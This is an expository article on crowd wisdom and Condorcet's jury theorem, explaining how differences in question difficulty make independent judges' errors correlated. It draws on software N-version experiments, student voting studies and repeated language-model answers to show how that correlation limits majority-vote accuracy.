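# Wisdom of crowds when questions differ in difficulty: why independent judges make correlated errors and what that does to aggregation

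## How votes are combined when judges are assumed independent

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a group's combined judgment to be more accurate than that of a typical member. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described the classic case, a county fair contest in which about eight hundred people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess, 1,207 pounds, was within 1% of the true weight. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, looked for the same effect in 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, with more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people. As the crowd's answer, they took the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice questions. On a single question, the crowd's answer beat roughly 65% of individual answers on average. Over all 20 questions in a subject area, the crowd beat roughly 85%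 of the people, because it was more consistent than even the best individuals, who sometimes did badly.

The simplest way to combine votes is to take the most popular answer. Whether this is also the best way, and how much to trust the result, depends on how the judges' errors are related. Most of the theory starts by assuming that these errors are unrelated.

A judge is anyone or anything that answers a question, such as a person or a language model. Each question has two options, A and B, and one of them is correct regardless of how people vote. Judge i's accuracy on a question q, written p_i(q), is the probability that the judge answers it correctly. The judge's average accuracy, x_i, is the average of p_i(q) over a set of questions. A track record measures average accuracy. For example, a doctor who has read 140 of 200 scans correctly has an average accuracy of about 70%, but could be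 almost always right on some kinds of scans and close to guessing on others.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the founding result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, the theorem assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability exceeds one half, and that judges are right or wrong independently of one another. If the number of judges is odd, the probability that the majority is right then rises as judges are added, and it approaches 1 as their number grows without limit.

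Nine judges who are each right 70% of the time show how quickly this works. The majority is correct when five, six, seven, eight or all nine of them are right. The probability that exactly k are right is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine, times 0.7 to the power k, times 0.3 to the power 9 − k. For k from five to nine this comes to 0.172, 0.267, 0.267, 0.156 and 0.040, which add up to 0.90. The same sum for other crowds gives these chances of a correct majority:

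| Number of judges | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% | Each right 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 78% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% | 90% |
| 21 | 17% | 83% | 97% |

The theorem also works in reverse, as the 40% column shows. When each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero as the crowd grows.

If judges vote independently and each is correct with probability x, where x is above one half, the share of correct votes approaches x as the number of judges grows. With nine judges at 70%, that share has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so the majority is still wrong fairly often. With 900 judges the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, and a wrong majority would require a share thirteen standard deviations below the expected 70%. Such near-certainty is hard to believe of 900 people who are each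 wrong 30% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls the infallibility of huge groups untenable and suggests that theorems implying it may count as arguments against their own premises.

### Weighing judges of unequal accuracy

Simple majority gives every judge one vote, so it ignores known differences in accuracy. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers five independent judges, two who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. If one of the two best judges decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. If all five vote and the majority wins, accuracy drops to 87.7%, since the three weaker judges can outvote the two stronger ones. The best rule is right 92.7% of the time. It follows the two strong judges when they agree, and otherwise follows the majority of the other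 three.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, yields the best rule for any group. Three conditions are enough. Before anyone votes, A and B are equally likely to be correct. Each judge is as accurate when A is correct as when B is. And once the correct answer is fixed, the judges' votes are independent of one another. Under the last condition, the probability of the whole set of votes is one factor per judge, multiplied together:

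P(votes | A is correct) = (product of x_i over the judges who voted A) × (product of 1 − x_i over the judges who voted B)

This is the product-form likelihood. If B is correct, the roles swap, and each judge who voted A contributes 1 − x_i while each judge who voted B contributes x_i. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods, and with equal priors only the ratio remains:

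P(A is correct | votes) / P(B is correct | votes) = (product of x_i/(1 − x_i) over the judges who voted A) ÷ (product of x_i/(1 − x_i) over the judges who voted B)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. Each judge then has a weight

w_i = log(x_i / (1 − x_i)),

the log-odds weight, and A is the more probable answer exactly when the weights of the judges who voted A add up to more than the weights of those who voted B. No other rule can do better on average, because this one picks the more probable option for every possible pattern of votes.

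Suppose that judges with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 vote for A, and a judge with an accuracy of 0.9 votes for B. The odds in favor of A are 7/3 × 3/2 ÷ 9, or about 0.39 to 1, so A has a 28% chance of being correct even though it won the vote two to one. Equivalently, each vote can be weighted by the natural logarithm of the judge's odds of being correct, which gives A a total of 0.85 + 0.41 = 1.26 and B a total of 2.20.

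Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied which decision rule a group should use when its members share a goal but differ in ability, such as three department heads who manage a firm. Shapley and Grofman credit them with independently discovering the log-odds weights, and report that the mathematics was already known in pattern recognition and automata theory.

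A judge's weight depends only on that judge's accuracy, but the judge's influence on the outcome also depends on who else is in the group. Shapley and Grofman show this with three judges whose accuracies are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the best judge outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest judge's accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, that judge's weight becomes 0.62. Any two judges then outweigh the third, and simple majority is the best rule.

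Simple majority can therefore be optimal even when some judges are more accurate than others. For an odd number n of judges, all better than chance, it is optimal when the weakest (n + 1)/2 of them together weigh at least as much as the rest. This condition always holds when all the judges are equally accurate, because their weights are then equal and positive, and comparing sums of weights amounts to counting votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to combine the answers of several language models, derives the same result and applies it to repeated answers sampled from a single model.

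When all judges have the same accuracy x, the odds that the winning option is correct depend only on its margin. If it leads by m votes, the odds are x/(1 − x) to the power m. At an accuracy of 70%, a vote of 5 to 4 or 50 to 49 gives the winner a 70% chance of being correct, the same as a single judge's vote. A unanimous vote of nine gives odds of about 2,050 to 1.

Some conditions in the derivation are easy to relax. If one option is more likely from the start, the log of the prior odds is added to the sum as a constant, and the less likely option needs a larger weighted majority to win. Ai and colleagues shuffle the options before presenting a question, so labels A and B are equally likely to be correct and each judge is equally accurate whichever one is correct. With K options, the same shuffling spreads wrong answers evenly over the wrong labels, and the weight becomes log((K − 1)x/(1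 − x)).

A judge whose probability of being correct is below one half gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that judge's vote for the opposite side. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, regards this as mathematically optimal but problematic in a real election, and uses weights that never fall below one.

### Independence given the question and independence given the true answer

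The votes of competent judges are usually correlated, because each vote tends to follow the truth. If one juror votes "guilty", the defendant is more likely to be guilty, so a second competent juror is more likely to vote "guilty" too. Independence is therefore plausible only if we hold something fixed, such as whether the defendant is guilty, and the choice of what to hold fixed makes a large difference.

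**Independence given the question** fixes one particular question q, with all its evidence and wording. Write V_i for judge i's vote. The condition is

P(V_1 = v_1, …, V_n = v_n | q) = P(V_1 = v_1 | q) × … × P(V_n = v_n | q).

If judges are independent on a question q, one judge's answer carries no information about how another will answer. The probability of a particular combination of right and wrong answers is then a product with one factor per judge. If judge i has accuracy p_i(q) on the question, the factor is p_i(q) when the judge is right and 1 − p_i(q) when the judge is wrong.

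**Independence given the true answer** fixes only which option is correct. The question itself is a random draw from the whole set. Writing S for the correct answer, the condition is

P(V_1 = v_1, …, V_n = v_n | S = s) = P(V_1 = v_1 | S = s) × … × P(V_n = v_n | S = s).

Among questions whose correct answer is s, one judge's vote is assumed to give no information about another's. The probability of a set of votes is then the product of one factor per judge, which is the judge's average accuracy x_i if the vote is correct and 1 − x_i if it is wrong.

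The log-odds weights contain x_i, so they assume that judges are independent given the true answer. The figure of 90% for nine judges assumes this too, if "right 70% of the time" describes a record over many questions. Someone who knew every p_i(q) could apply the same derivation to one fixed question and would need only independence given the question. But Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, points out that these numbers usually can't be known. To know whether judges are more likely right than wrong on a particular case, an observer has to know whether the evidence in that case is misleading, and that can be harder to establish than the correct answer.

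Judges' votes can be statistically dependent even if the judges did not talk to each other or voted in secret, which are the usual grounds for assuming independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this inference a "tempting mistake". Judges who never meet may still have heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same overheated room. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who see more good in a defendant when the weather is sunny. Among cases in which the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit makes it more likely that the sun was shining, and therefore more likely that a second juror votes to acquit. The votes remain correlated even when the true answer is fixed, because the weather influences both jurors and varies from case to case.

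Isolation supports only a weaker claim. Dietrich and Spiekermann take it from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that things that do not influence each other are independent once all their common causes are fixed. Fixing the question, in Dietrich's sense, means fixing all these common causes, even the room temperature. The remaining chance comes from causes that affect only one judge, such as a bad night's sleep or a moment's inattention while the witness was speaking. So if the judges did not confer, it is reasonable to assume that their votes are independent given the question. Fixing only the true answer lets everything else about the question vary, and this variation may move all the judges together even if they vote in secret and isolation.

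The theorem needs competence and independence to hold for the same probabilities. Dietrich traces the confusion to a "tempting but sloppy argument" that supports them with different ones. An advocate of the theorem first argues that judges in criminal cases are competent because misleading evidence is the exception, so over many cases they are right more often than not. The advocate then argues that the judges are independent because, given the evidence in this case and a secret ballot, nothing remains that could connect their votes. Each claim is plausible where it applies, but the first concerns a case drawn at random and the second concerns one fixed case. Anyone who multiplies average accuracies together makes the same switch, because when some questions are harder than others, votes that are independent on each question are correlated over the set.

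## How varying difficulty makes independent judges err together

Suppose two judges each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, and their answers are independent given the question. If the set mixes easy and hard questions, a wrong answer from the first judge makes it more likely that the question is hard, and therefore that the second judge is wrong too. The strength of this correlation depends only on how the judges' accuracies vary from question to question.

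### From accuracy on each question to correlated errors

Let C_i be 1 when judge i is correct and 0 when judge i is wrong, and let the question q be a random draw from the set. On one fixed question, independence given the question makes the probability that judges i and j are both correct a product:

P(both correct | q) = p_i(q) × p_j(q)

Over the whole set, the probability that both are correct is the average of this product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together: it is the average, over questions, of one quantity's deviation from its mean times the other's. The averages here are x_i and x_j, so

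P(both correct) = x_i × x_j + Cov(p_i(q), p_j(q))

The product C_i × C_j is 1 exactly when both judges are correct, so its average is the probability on the left. Moving x_i × x_j to that side gives the covariance of the two judges' correctness:

Cov(C_i, C_j) = Cov(p_i(q), p_j(q))

The covariance is positive when judges i and j tend to do better than usual on the same questions. Their errors have the same covariance as their successes, because swapping "correct" for "wrong" reverses the sign of both judges' deviations from their averages and leaves the product unchanged.

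Fixing the true answer does not remove this covariance. If the options are in random order, questions whose answer is A are as likely to be hard as questions whose answer is B. Knowing the answer therefore gives no information about difficulty, and the covariance is the same within each group. The product-form likelihood omits this covariance.

Now let the two judges be equally accurate on every question, so that p_i(q) = p_j(q) = p(q). The covariance then becomes the variance of p(q), which cannot be negative. To turn it into a correlation, we divide by the variance of a single judge's correctness, which is x(1 − x):

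ρ = Var(p) / (x(1 − x))

The error correlation ρ is 0 when accuracy is the same on every question, and 1 when the judges are certain to be right on some questions and certain to be wrong on the rest. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) credit the formula to Philip Boland (1989) and Krishna Ladha (1992), and point out that ρ here measures differences in difficulty, not interaction between the judges.

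A simple example will serve for the rest of the calculations. Half the questions are easy, and every judge has an accuracy of 0.9 on them. The other half are hard, and every judge has an accuracy of 0.5, which is guessing. The average accuracy x is 0.7. Each p(q) lies 0.2 away from this average, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and ρ = 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19. For two judges the probabilities are:

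| Outcome | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole set | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Both wrong | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Among questions of the same difficulty, the judges are independent. Across the whole set, they are both right or both wrong more often than independent judges would be. If the first judge is wrong, the probability that the question is hard rises from 50% to 83%, because five out of six wrong answers come from hard questions. The second judge's chance of being wrong therefore rises from 30% to 43%.

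Ai and colleagues give a starker example in an appendix where they drop the assumption of independence given the true answer. Two judges guess on the same 30% of questions and know the answer to the other 70%. Each has an average accuracy of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 0.85, and the product of the two accuracies is 0.7225. The actual probability that both are right is 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 = 0.775. The difference, 0.0525, is the variance of p(q), and ρ is 0.41. Multiplying the error rates is proportionally further off, giving a 2.25% chance that both judges are wrong when the actual chance is 7.5%. Both judges guess on every question that either gets wrong, so when one is wrong, the other has a 50% chance of being wrong too.

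Together with average accuracy, ρ determines how often two equally accurate judges are both wrong, but not how often three are all wrong. A second set of questions has the same average accuracy (0.7), variance (0.04) and ρ as the running example, but its accuracy is 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and 0.3 on the remaining fifth, which are misleading. Three judges are all wrong on 6.3% of the questions in the running example and 7.5% in the second set, compared with 2.7% in both if errors were independent. The probability for a larger group depends on the whole distribution of p(q), so two sets with the same ρ can differ in how much a large crowd gains from voting.

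### Why independently written programs fail on the same inputs

Much of this theory comes from software engineering. Engineers had long made hardware more reliable by running several copies of a component, and some proposed doing the same with software. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority output. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a very reliable system. Designers applied the idea by using pairs of programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signaling.

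In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked when the assumption of independent failure would hold. In their model, the judge is a program drawn at random from all those a population of programmers might write for a given specification, and the question is an input drawn at random from those that occur in use. A program either always fails on a given input or never does, so once the input is fixed, only the choice of program is random. The "intensity" of an input is the share of the population's programs that fail on it, or 1 − p(q) in the notation used here. Because programs are drawn independently, any two fail independently on a fixed input.

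Eckhardt and Lee proved that the programs fail independently over all inputs if and only if the intensity is constant, except on inputs that have zero probability of occurring. As derived above, the covariance of two programs' failures equals the variance of the intensity, which is zero only when the intensity is constant. Conversely, if the intensity is constant, the probability that any number of programs all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, which are all equal.

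Eckhardt and Lee use an example of two similar coins to show that this is not peculiar to software. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26 instead of 0.25. Anyone who multiplies average failure rates implicitly assumes that every input is equally difficult, which they think is unlikely in most applications.

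Assuming independence is no safer when failure rates are low. In Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical case, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. An average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. The error correlation is only about 0.03, but two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independence would predict. The general ratio is 1 + ρx/(1 − x), where ρ is the error correlation and x is the average probability of a correct answer, so a small correlation matters more when errors are rarer. In the running example the ratio is only 1.44. Eckhardt and Lee calculate that majority voting would need seventeen programs to bring the hypothetical system's failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

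Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restate the result as a conditional probability. If one program has failed on a random input, the chance that a second also fails on it exceeds the average failure rate by the variance of the difficulty divided by that rate. In the running example this chance is 0.3 + 0.04/0.3, the 43% found above.

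Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by email. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program so that they would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran each program on a million random tests and compared its output with that of a program that had already been run on several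 million.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations more than expected. The excess was proportionally larger for three or more failures, with less than one such test expected and 704 observed. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

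Programs from different universities failed on the same tests, so a shared teacher or course does not explain this. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. If the two had failed independently, they probably would never have failed on the same test. The dependence varied between pairs, though, and many pairs never failed together.

The faults suggest why some inputs were harder than others. Several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which fails when numerical precision is limited. Roughly half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. On a questionnaire, the programmers gave "surprisingly similar" answers about which parts of the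 problem had given them the most trouble.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistakes. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch faults unique to one program more easily, so that the remaining faults are disproportionately shared ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only a single small program. It rules out independent failure for these programs and shows how inaccurate the product formula can be even when programmers work separately.

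### Judges who find different questions hard

Eckhardt and Lee's theorem covers judges drawn from a single population, who all have the same p(q). The result holds for the average over many random pairs, so a particular pair need not err together even when difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may fail on entirely separate inputs, and they compare drawing conclusions from one such pair to calling a coin biased after two tosses.

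Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs from different populations, for example because teams must use different programming languages or design methods. Each population has its own difficulty for each input. In Popov and Littlewood's derivation, the probability that two programs, one from each population, both fail on the same input is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. This is the general formula for judges i and j, and the covariance can be positive, zero or negative.

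The running example shows all three. Suppose the two halves of the set are history and chemistry, and every judge has an accuracy of 0.9 on one half and 0.5 on the other. If two judges are both historians, the covariance is 0.04 and ρ is 0.19, as before. If one is a historian and the other a chemist, their accuracies move in opposite directions, so the covariance is −0.04 and ρ is −0.19. They are both right on 45% of the questions and both wrong on 5%, where independent errors would give 49% and 9%. If the two judges' strong halves instead overlap in exactly a quarter of all the questions, their errors are uncorrelated even though difficulty varies for each of them. Their chance of both being right is then the average of 0.81, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.25, which is 0.49, the same as for independent errors.

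Engineers have deliberately tried to produce this kind of complementarity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the hope that people who work in different ways will write different programs, and that different programs will fail in different situations. Ideally, one program would be especially unlikely to fail where the other is especially likely to. But different programs can still fail in the same situations, because two teams that use different languages may make mistakes on the same part of the specification.

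The larger the crowd, the less negatively correlated its judges' errors can be. The number of correct judges can't have a negative variance, so if n equally accurate judges all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). Two judges could in principle have a correlation of −1, but the limit is −0.125 for nine judges and about −0.01 for a hundred, so the errors of a large crowd can at best be close to uncorrelated.

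The covariance between two judges' accuracies cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, so the correlation is highest when their accuracies rise and fall together across questions. Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which all judges come from a single population, is therefore the worst case. Repeated answers from one language model come close to it, because they all come from the same distribution and p(q) is identical for all of these "judges". Fortuna and Bertalanič repeatedly asked thirteen open-weight models the questions from five tests of mathematics, knowledge and science. Within a single model, the correlation between answers' correctness ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. On average, then, more than three quarters of the variance in correctness lay between questions rather than between repeated answers to the same question.

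In most of these runs, the models gave a final answer before any explanation. Two models reasoned first regardless of the instructions, and their average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others. For five models of similar size from different developers, the average correlation was 0.78 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.54 between answers from different models. Some of the variation in a model's accuracy is therefore specific to that model, and a good part is common to all five.

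### Whether difficulty belongs to the question

The size of the effect in a human crowd depends on whether people find the same questions hard. Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2012), in *Collective Adoption of Max-Min Strategy in an Information Cascade Voting Experiment*, have direct evidence, although their main subject was how people copy one another's choices. They gave the same 120 two-choice questions to two groups of Hokkaido University students, one of 57 and one of 63. The students first answered without seeing anyone else's choice. If difficulty is a property of the question, the share of one group that answers a question correctly should predict the share in the other.

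The correlation between the two groups' results over the 120 questions was 0.90. In a second experiment, where two groups of 52 students answered the same questions, it was 0.82. *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (2011), an earlier report on the second experiment, says that the two groups took part independently of each other.

These correlations are close to the highest that groups of this size could produce. With about sixty people in a group, chance alone shifts the share of correct answers on a question by around six percentage points, so even two groups with the same underlying accuracy on every question would have results that correlate at only about 0.9. For the second experiment, with groups of 52 and a slightly narrower spread of accuracies, the maximum is about 0.86.

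The correlation of 0.90 between groups is much higher than the error correlation between two individuals, because averaging over sixty people removes most of the luck in each person's answer and leaves the effect of difficulty. The luck in one group is unrelated to the luck in the other, so the covariance between the two groups' results estimates the variance of p(q). In the first experiment this variance is about 0.03 and average accuracy is about 58%, so the error correlation between two individual students is roughly 0.12, somewhat lower than in the running example.

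Some questions were misleading as well as hard. In the first experiment, fewer than 35% of answers were correct in 26 of the 240 results (120 questions in each of two groups). A group of sixty people who all guessed would score that low on about one question in a hundred. Mori and colleagues attributed very low scores to some bias in the question and left them out of their analysis of copying, because their model assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly between the two options. These questions have to be included when calculating the error correlation, because an accuracy far below average adds a great deal to the variance of p(q).

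Both groups came from the same university, and in the first experiment all the students came from its literature department. A question that both groups found hard may have been hard for literature students in particular, and engineers might have found it easy. The experiments show that difficulty is stable within one population, which is the case Eckhardt and Lee's theorem describes. They did not test how much of that difficulty would carry over to judges with a different education, for whom the covariance could be smaller.

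## How much a larger crowd can still gain

Condorcet's formula for the accuracy of a majority applies to one fixed question, where the judges are independent. For a set of questions, we have to compute the majority's accuracy on each question and then average the results. Averaging the judges' accuracy first and putting the average into the formula can give a very different answer.

In the running example, a majority of nine judges is right with probability 0.999 on an easy question, where each judge has an accuracy of 0.9, and with probability 0.5 on a hard question, where each judge guesses. The average is 0.75, whereas the formula gives 0.90 for nine independent judges with an accuracy of 0.7. Voting therefore gains five percentage points over a single judge instead of twenty. Adding more judges would make no noticeable difference, because the majority is already almost always right on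 easy questions and would still be right only half the time on hard ones.

The table compares this with the second set from the previous section, which has the same average accuracy and error correlation but includes misleading questions. In that set, accuracy is 0.3 on a fifth of the questions and 0.8 on the rest.

| Number of judges | If errors were independent | Running example | Set with misleading questions |
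|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| 13 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 80.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% | 80% |

### The accuracy ceiling

The last row follows from the law of large numbers. On a fixed question q, the share of correct votes approaches p(q) as the crowd grows. If p(q) is above one half, the majority is almost certainly right. If p(q) is below one half, the majority is almost certainly wrong. If p(q) is exactly one half, neither side has an advantage, and an odd number of judges gets the question right half the time. Averaging over the questions gives

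ceiling = (share of questions with p(q) > ½) + ½ × (share of questions with p(q) = ½)

Eckhardt and Lee derived the same limit for programs. They expressed it as a failure rate, which is the share of inputs on which more than half the population of programs fails, plus half the share on which exactly half fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the limit for juries, where the evidence may point toward the truth, away from it or in neither direction, and the group "cannot beat the facts". When a question has more than two options, a large crowd's most popular answer is right if judges give the correct answer more often than any other.

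The ceiling depends only on whether accuracy on each question is above, below or equal to one half, so a tiny change in accuracy can move it a long way. If accuracy on the hard questions in the running example were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 75% to 100%. At 0.49 it would fall to 50%. Crowds of realistic size would be affected much less. With 101 judges, the majority would be right on 79% of the questions if accuracy on the hard ones were 0.51, and on 71% if it were 0.49. On a single question with an accuracy of 0.51, it takes nearly 7,000 judges to make the majority right 95% of the time. When accuracy is close to one half, the ceiling is therefore a poor estimate of how accurate the crowds that people actually assemble will be.

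### Hard questions and misleading questions

Judges can only guess on a hard question, but a misleading question makes a large crowd reliably wrong. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of being right, the majority of a 21-person crowd is right only 3% of the time. When judges must choose between two options, a wrong answer looks the same whether the judge guessed or felt sure.

Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, separated the two by adding a third option, "I am not sure". They asked 52 students at a large university five questions and paid ten tokens for a correct answer, six for "I am not sure" and nothing for a wrong answer. A guess earned five tokens on average, so students who had no idea earned more on average by choosing "I am not sure". Each student answered every question ten times, and between rounds saw how the students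 connected to them in the network had answered.

Two of the questions were equally difficult by the usual measure, since 75% of the students failed to answer each one correctly in the first round. One was a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. The other asked whether a picture contained more black or white dots, and the experimenters had adjusted the picture until they thought nobody could tell. In the first round, 46% of the students chose a wrong answer on the card puzzle, compared with 16% on the dots question, where most said they were unsure. By the tenth round, 27% answered the card puzzle correctly and 82% answered the dots question correctly.

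The final votes were not independent, because the students were watching one another. The experimenters had also announced that someone in the group knew the answer to the dots question, which gave the others a good reason to follow the emerging majority. But the first-round answers were independent, and they showed the same pattern. If everyone who was unsure had tossed a coin, accuracy would have been about 0.40 on the card puzzle and 0.55 on the dots, so a large crowd voting once, in isolation, would get the card puzzle wrong and the dots right.

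Girard and colleagues also checked whether the same people were fooled repeatedly. The seven students who gave wrong first answers to both logic puzzles did slightly better overall than the fourteen who gave no wrong first answers. This is weak evidence because there were so few people and questions, but it fits the idea that whether people are misled depends more on the question than on the judge.

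In *Information, Individual Errors, and Collective Performance*, Miller (1994) graded the most popular answers on 127 past multiple-choice tests from undergraduate classes as if one student had given them. On average, students scored 61.7%, the most popular answers 86.6%, and the best student in each class 92.1%. The most popular answers outscored the average student on every test.

The missing 13% comes from questions on which a wrong answer was the most popular or tied for first place. Some of these questions contained an attractive wrong option, and when Miller reused them in later semesters, the answers clustered in the same way, so more students would not have corrected them. The score of 86.6% is therefore close to the ceiling for students of this kind on tests of this kind, and that ceiling can be far above the accuracy of an individual.

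### When more judges make the majority worse

The set with misleading questions reaches 80.7% with 13 judges and then declines toward 80%. To see why, add two judges to an odd crowd of n. They change the outcome only if one side leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote for the other side. On a question with accuracy p, the majority's chance of being right changes by

(2p − 1) × (number of ways to choose (n − 1)/2 judges out of n) × (p(1 − p))^((n + 1)/2)

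Adding two judges makes the majority more accurate when p, the chance that each judge is right, is above one half, and less accurate when p is below it. As the crowd grows, each new pair changes accuracy by roughly 4p(1 − p) times as much as the pair before. That factor is 0.64 on questions that judges get right with probability 0.8, and 0.84 on the misleading ones. The gains therefore shrink faster than the losses, and beyond 13 judges the losses are larger.

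Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in hypothetical populations of programs. In one, the system's failure rate is lowest with seven programs and rises as more are added, though it stays below that of a single program. In another, it falls at first but ends up above the single program's rate. In their simplest case, every program works except on a small set of inputs, and 60% of the programs fail on each of those. A single program fails on 60% of those inputs on average, while a majority vote among very many programs fails on all of them, so voting raises the failure rate by two thirds. They thought this case highly unlikely in practice, but it shows that a low average failure rate does not guarantee that voting helps. If failures were independent, an average failure rate below one half would be enough.

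They also proved that a majority of any odd size is, on average, at least as accurate as a single judge if p(q) exceeds one half by any given margin at least as often as it falls short by that margin. For example, an accuracy of 0.7 must be at least as common as 0.3, and 0.9 at least as common as 0.1. The running example meets this condition. The set with misleading questions does not, because accuracy is 0.3 on a fifth of its questions and never 0.7. Every crowd still beats a single judge on that set, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

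### The effective number of votes

A common way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges the correlated crowd is worth. Suppose N judges have the same average accuracy x, and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the share of correct votes is

x(1 − x)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For M independent judges it would be x(1 − x)/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

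M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ. In the running example, where ρ is 4/21, nine judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 5.0, and no crowd is equivalent to more than 5.25. Fortuna and Bertalanič trace the formula for M to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who used it for samples whose members resemble one another.

This correctly describes how much the vote share varies, but it is a poor guide to how often the majority is right. Five independent judges with an accuracy of 0.7 would be right 84% of the time, but the majority in the running example is never right more than 75% of the time, which is less than three independent judges would achieve. The formula can also underestimate the majority's accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half. Then x is 0.75, ρ is 0.12 and the limit is 8.3 effective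 votes, which would put the majority's accuracy at about 95%. Because accuracy is above one half on every question, the majority's accuracy actually approaches 100% as the crowd grows, and 101 judges already reach 99%.

The majority's accuracy depends on how often the share of correct votes exceeds one half, which the variance of that share alone does not determine. In a very large crowd, the share on a question is practically equal to p(q). In the running example it is therefore either 0.9 or 0.5, whereas five independent judges produce shares scattered around 0.7.

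The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can fall far below the mean, so it gives a lower bound on the ceiling for crowds with the same average accuracy and variance. With an average accuracy of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04, accuracy can be at or below one half on at most 50% of the questions, so the ceiling is at least 50%. The running example gets arbitrarily close to this minimum as accuracy on its hard questions approaches 0.5 from below. If accuracy is instead 0.55 on 64% of the questions and about 0.97 on the rest, the mean and variance are the same but the ceiling is 100%. Knowing x and ρ therefore only places the ceiling between 50% and 100%.

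Kaniovski (2008) reached a similar conclusion for juries in general, without tying the correlation to difficulty. Positive correlation lowers a jury's accuracy under one way of constructing the joint distribution of votes, but it has no effect for a certain family of distributions. Kaniovski therefore computed the highest and lowest jury accuracy compatible with a given individual accuracy and dependence structure.

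### Jury theorems with weaker assumptions

The easiest assumption of Condorcet's theorem to drop is that all judges are equally accurate. In 1989 Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that if judges are independent and their average accuracy stays above one half, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100% as the crowd grows. This average is taken over judges, not over questions. Judges who are usually right can outvote one who is always wrong, but if a question misleads everyone, no judges are left to outvote the error.

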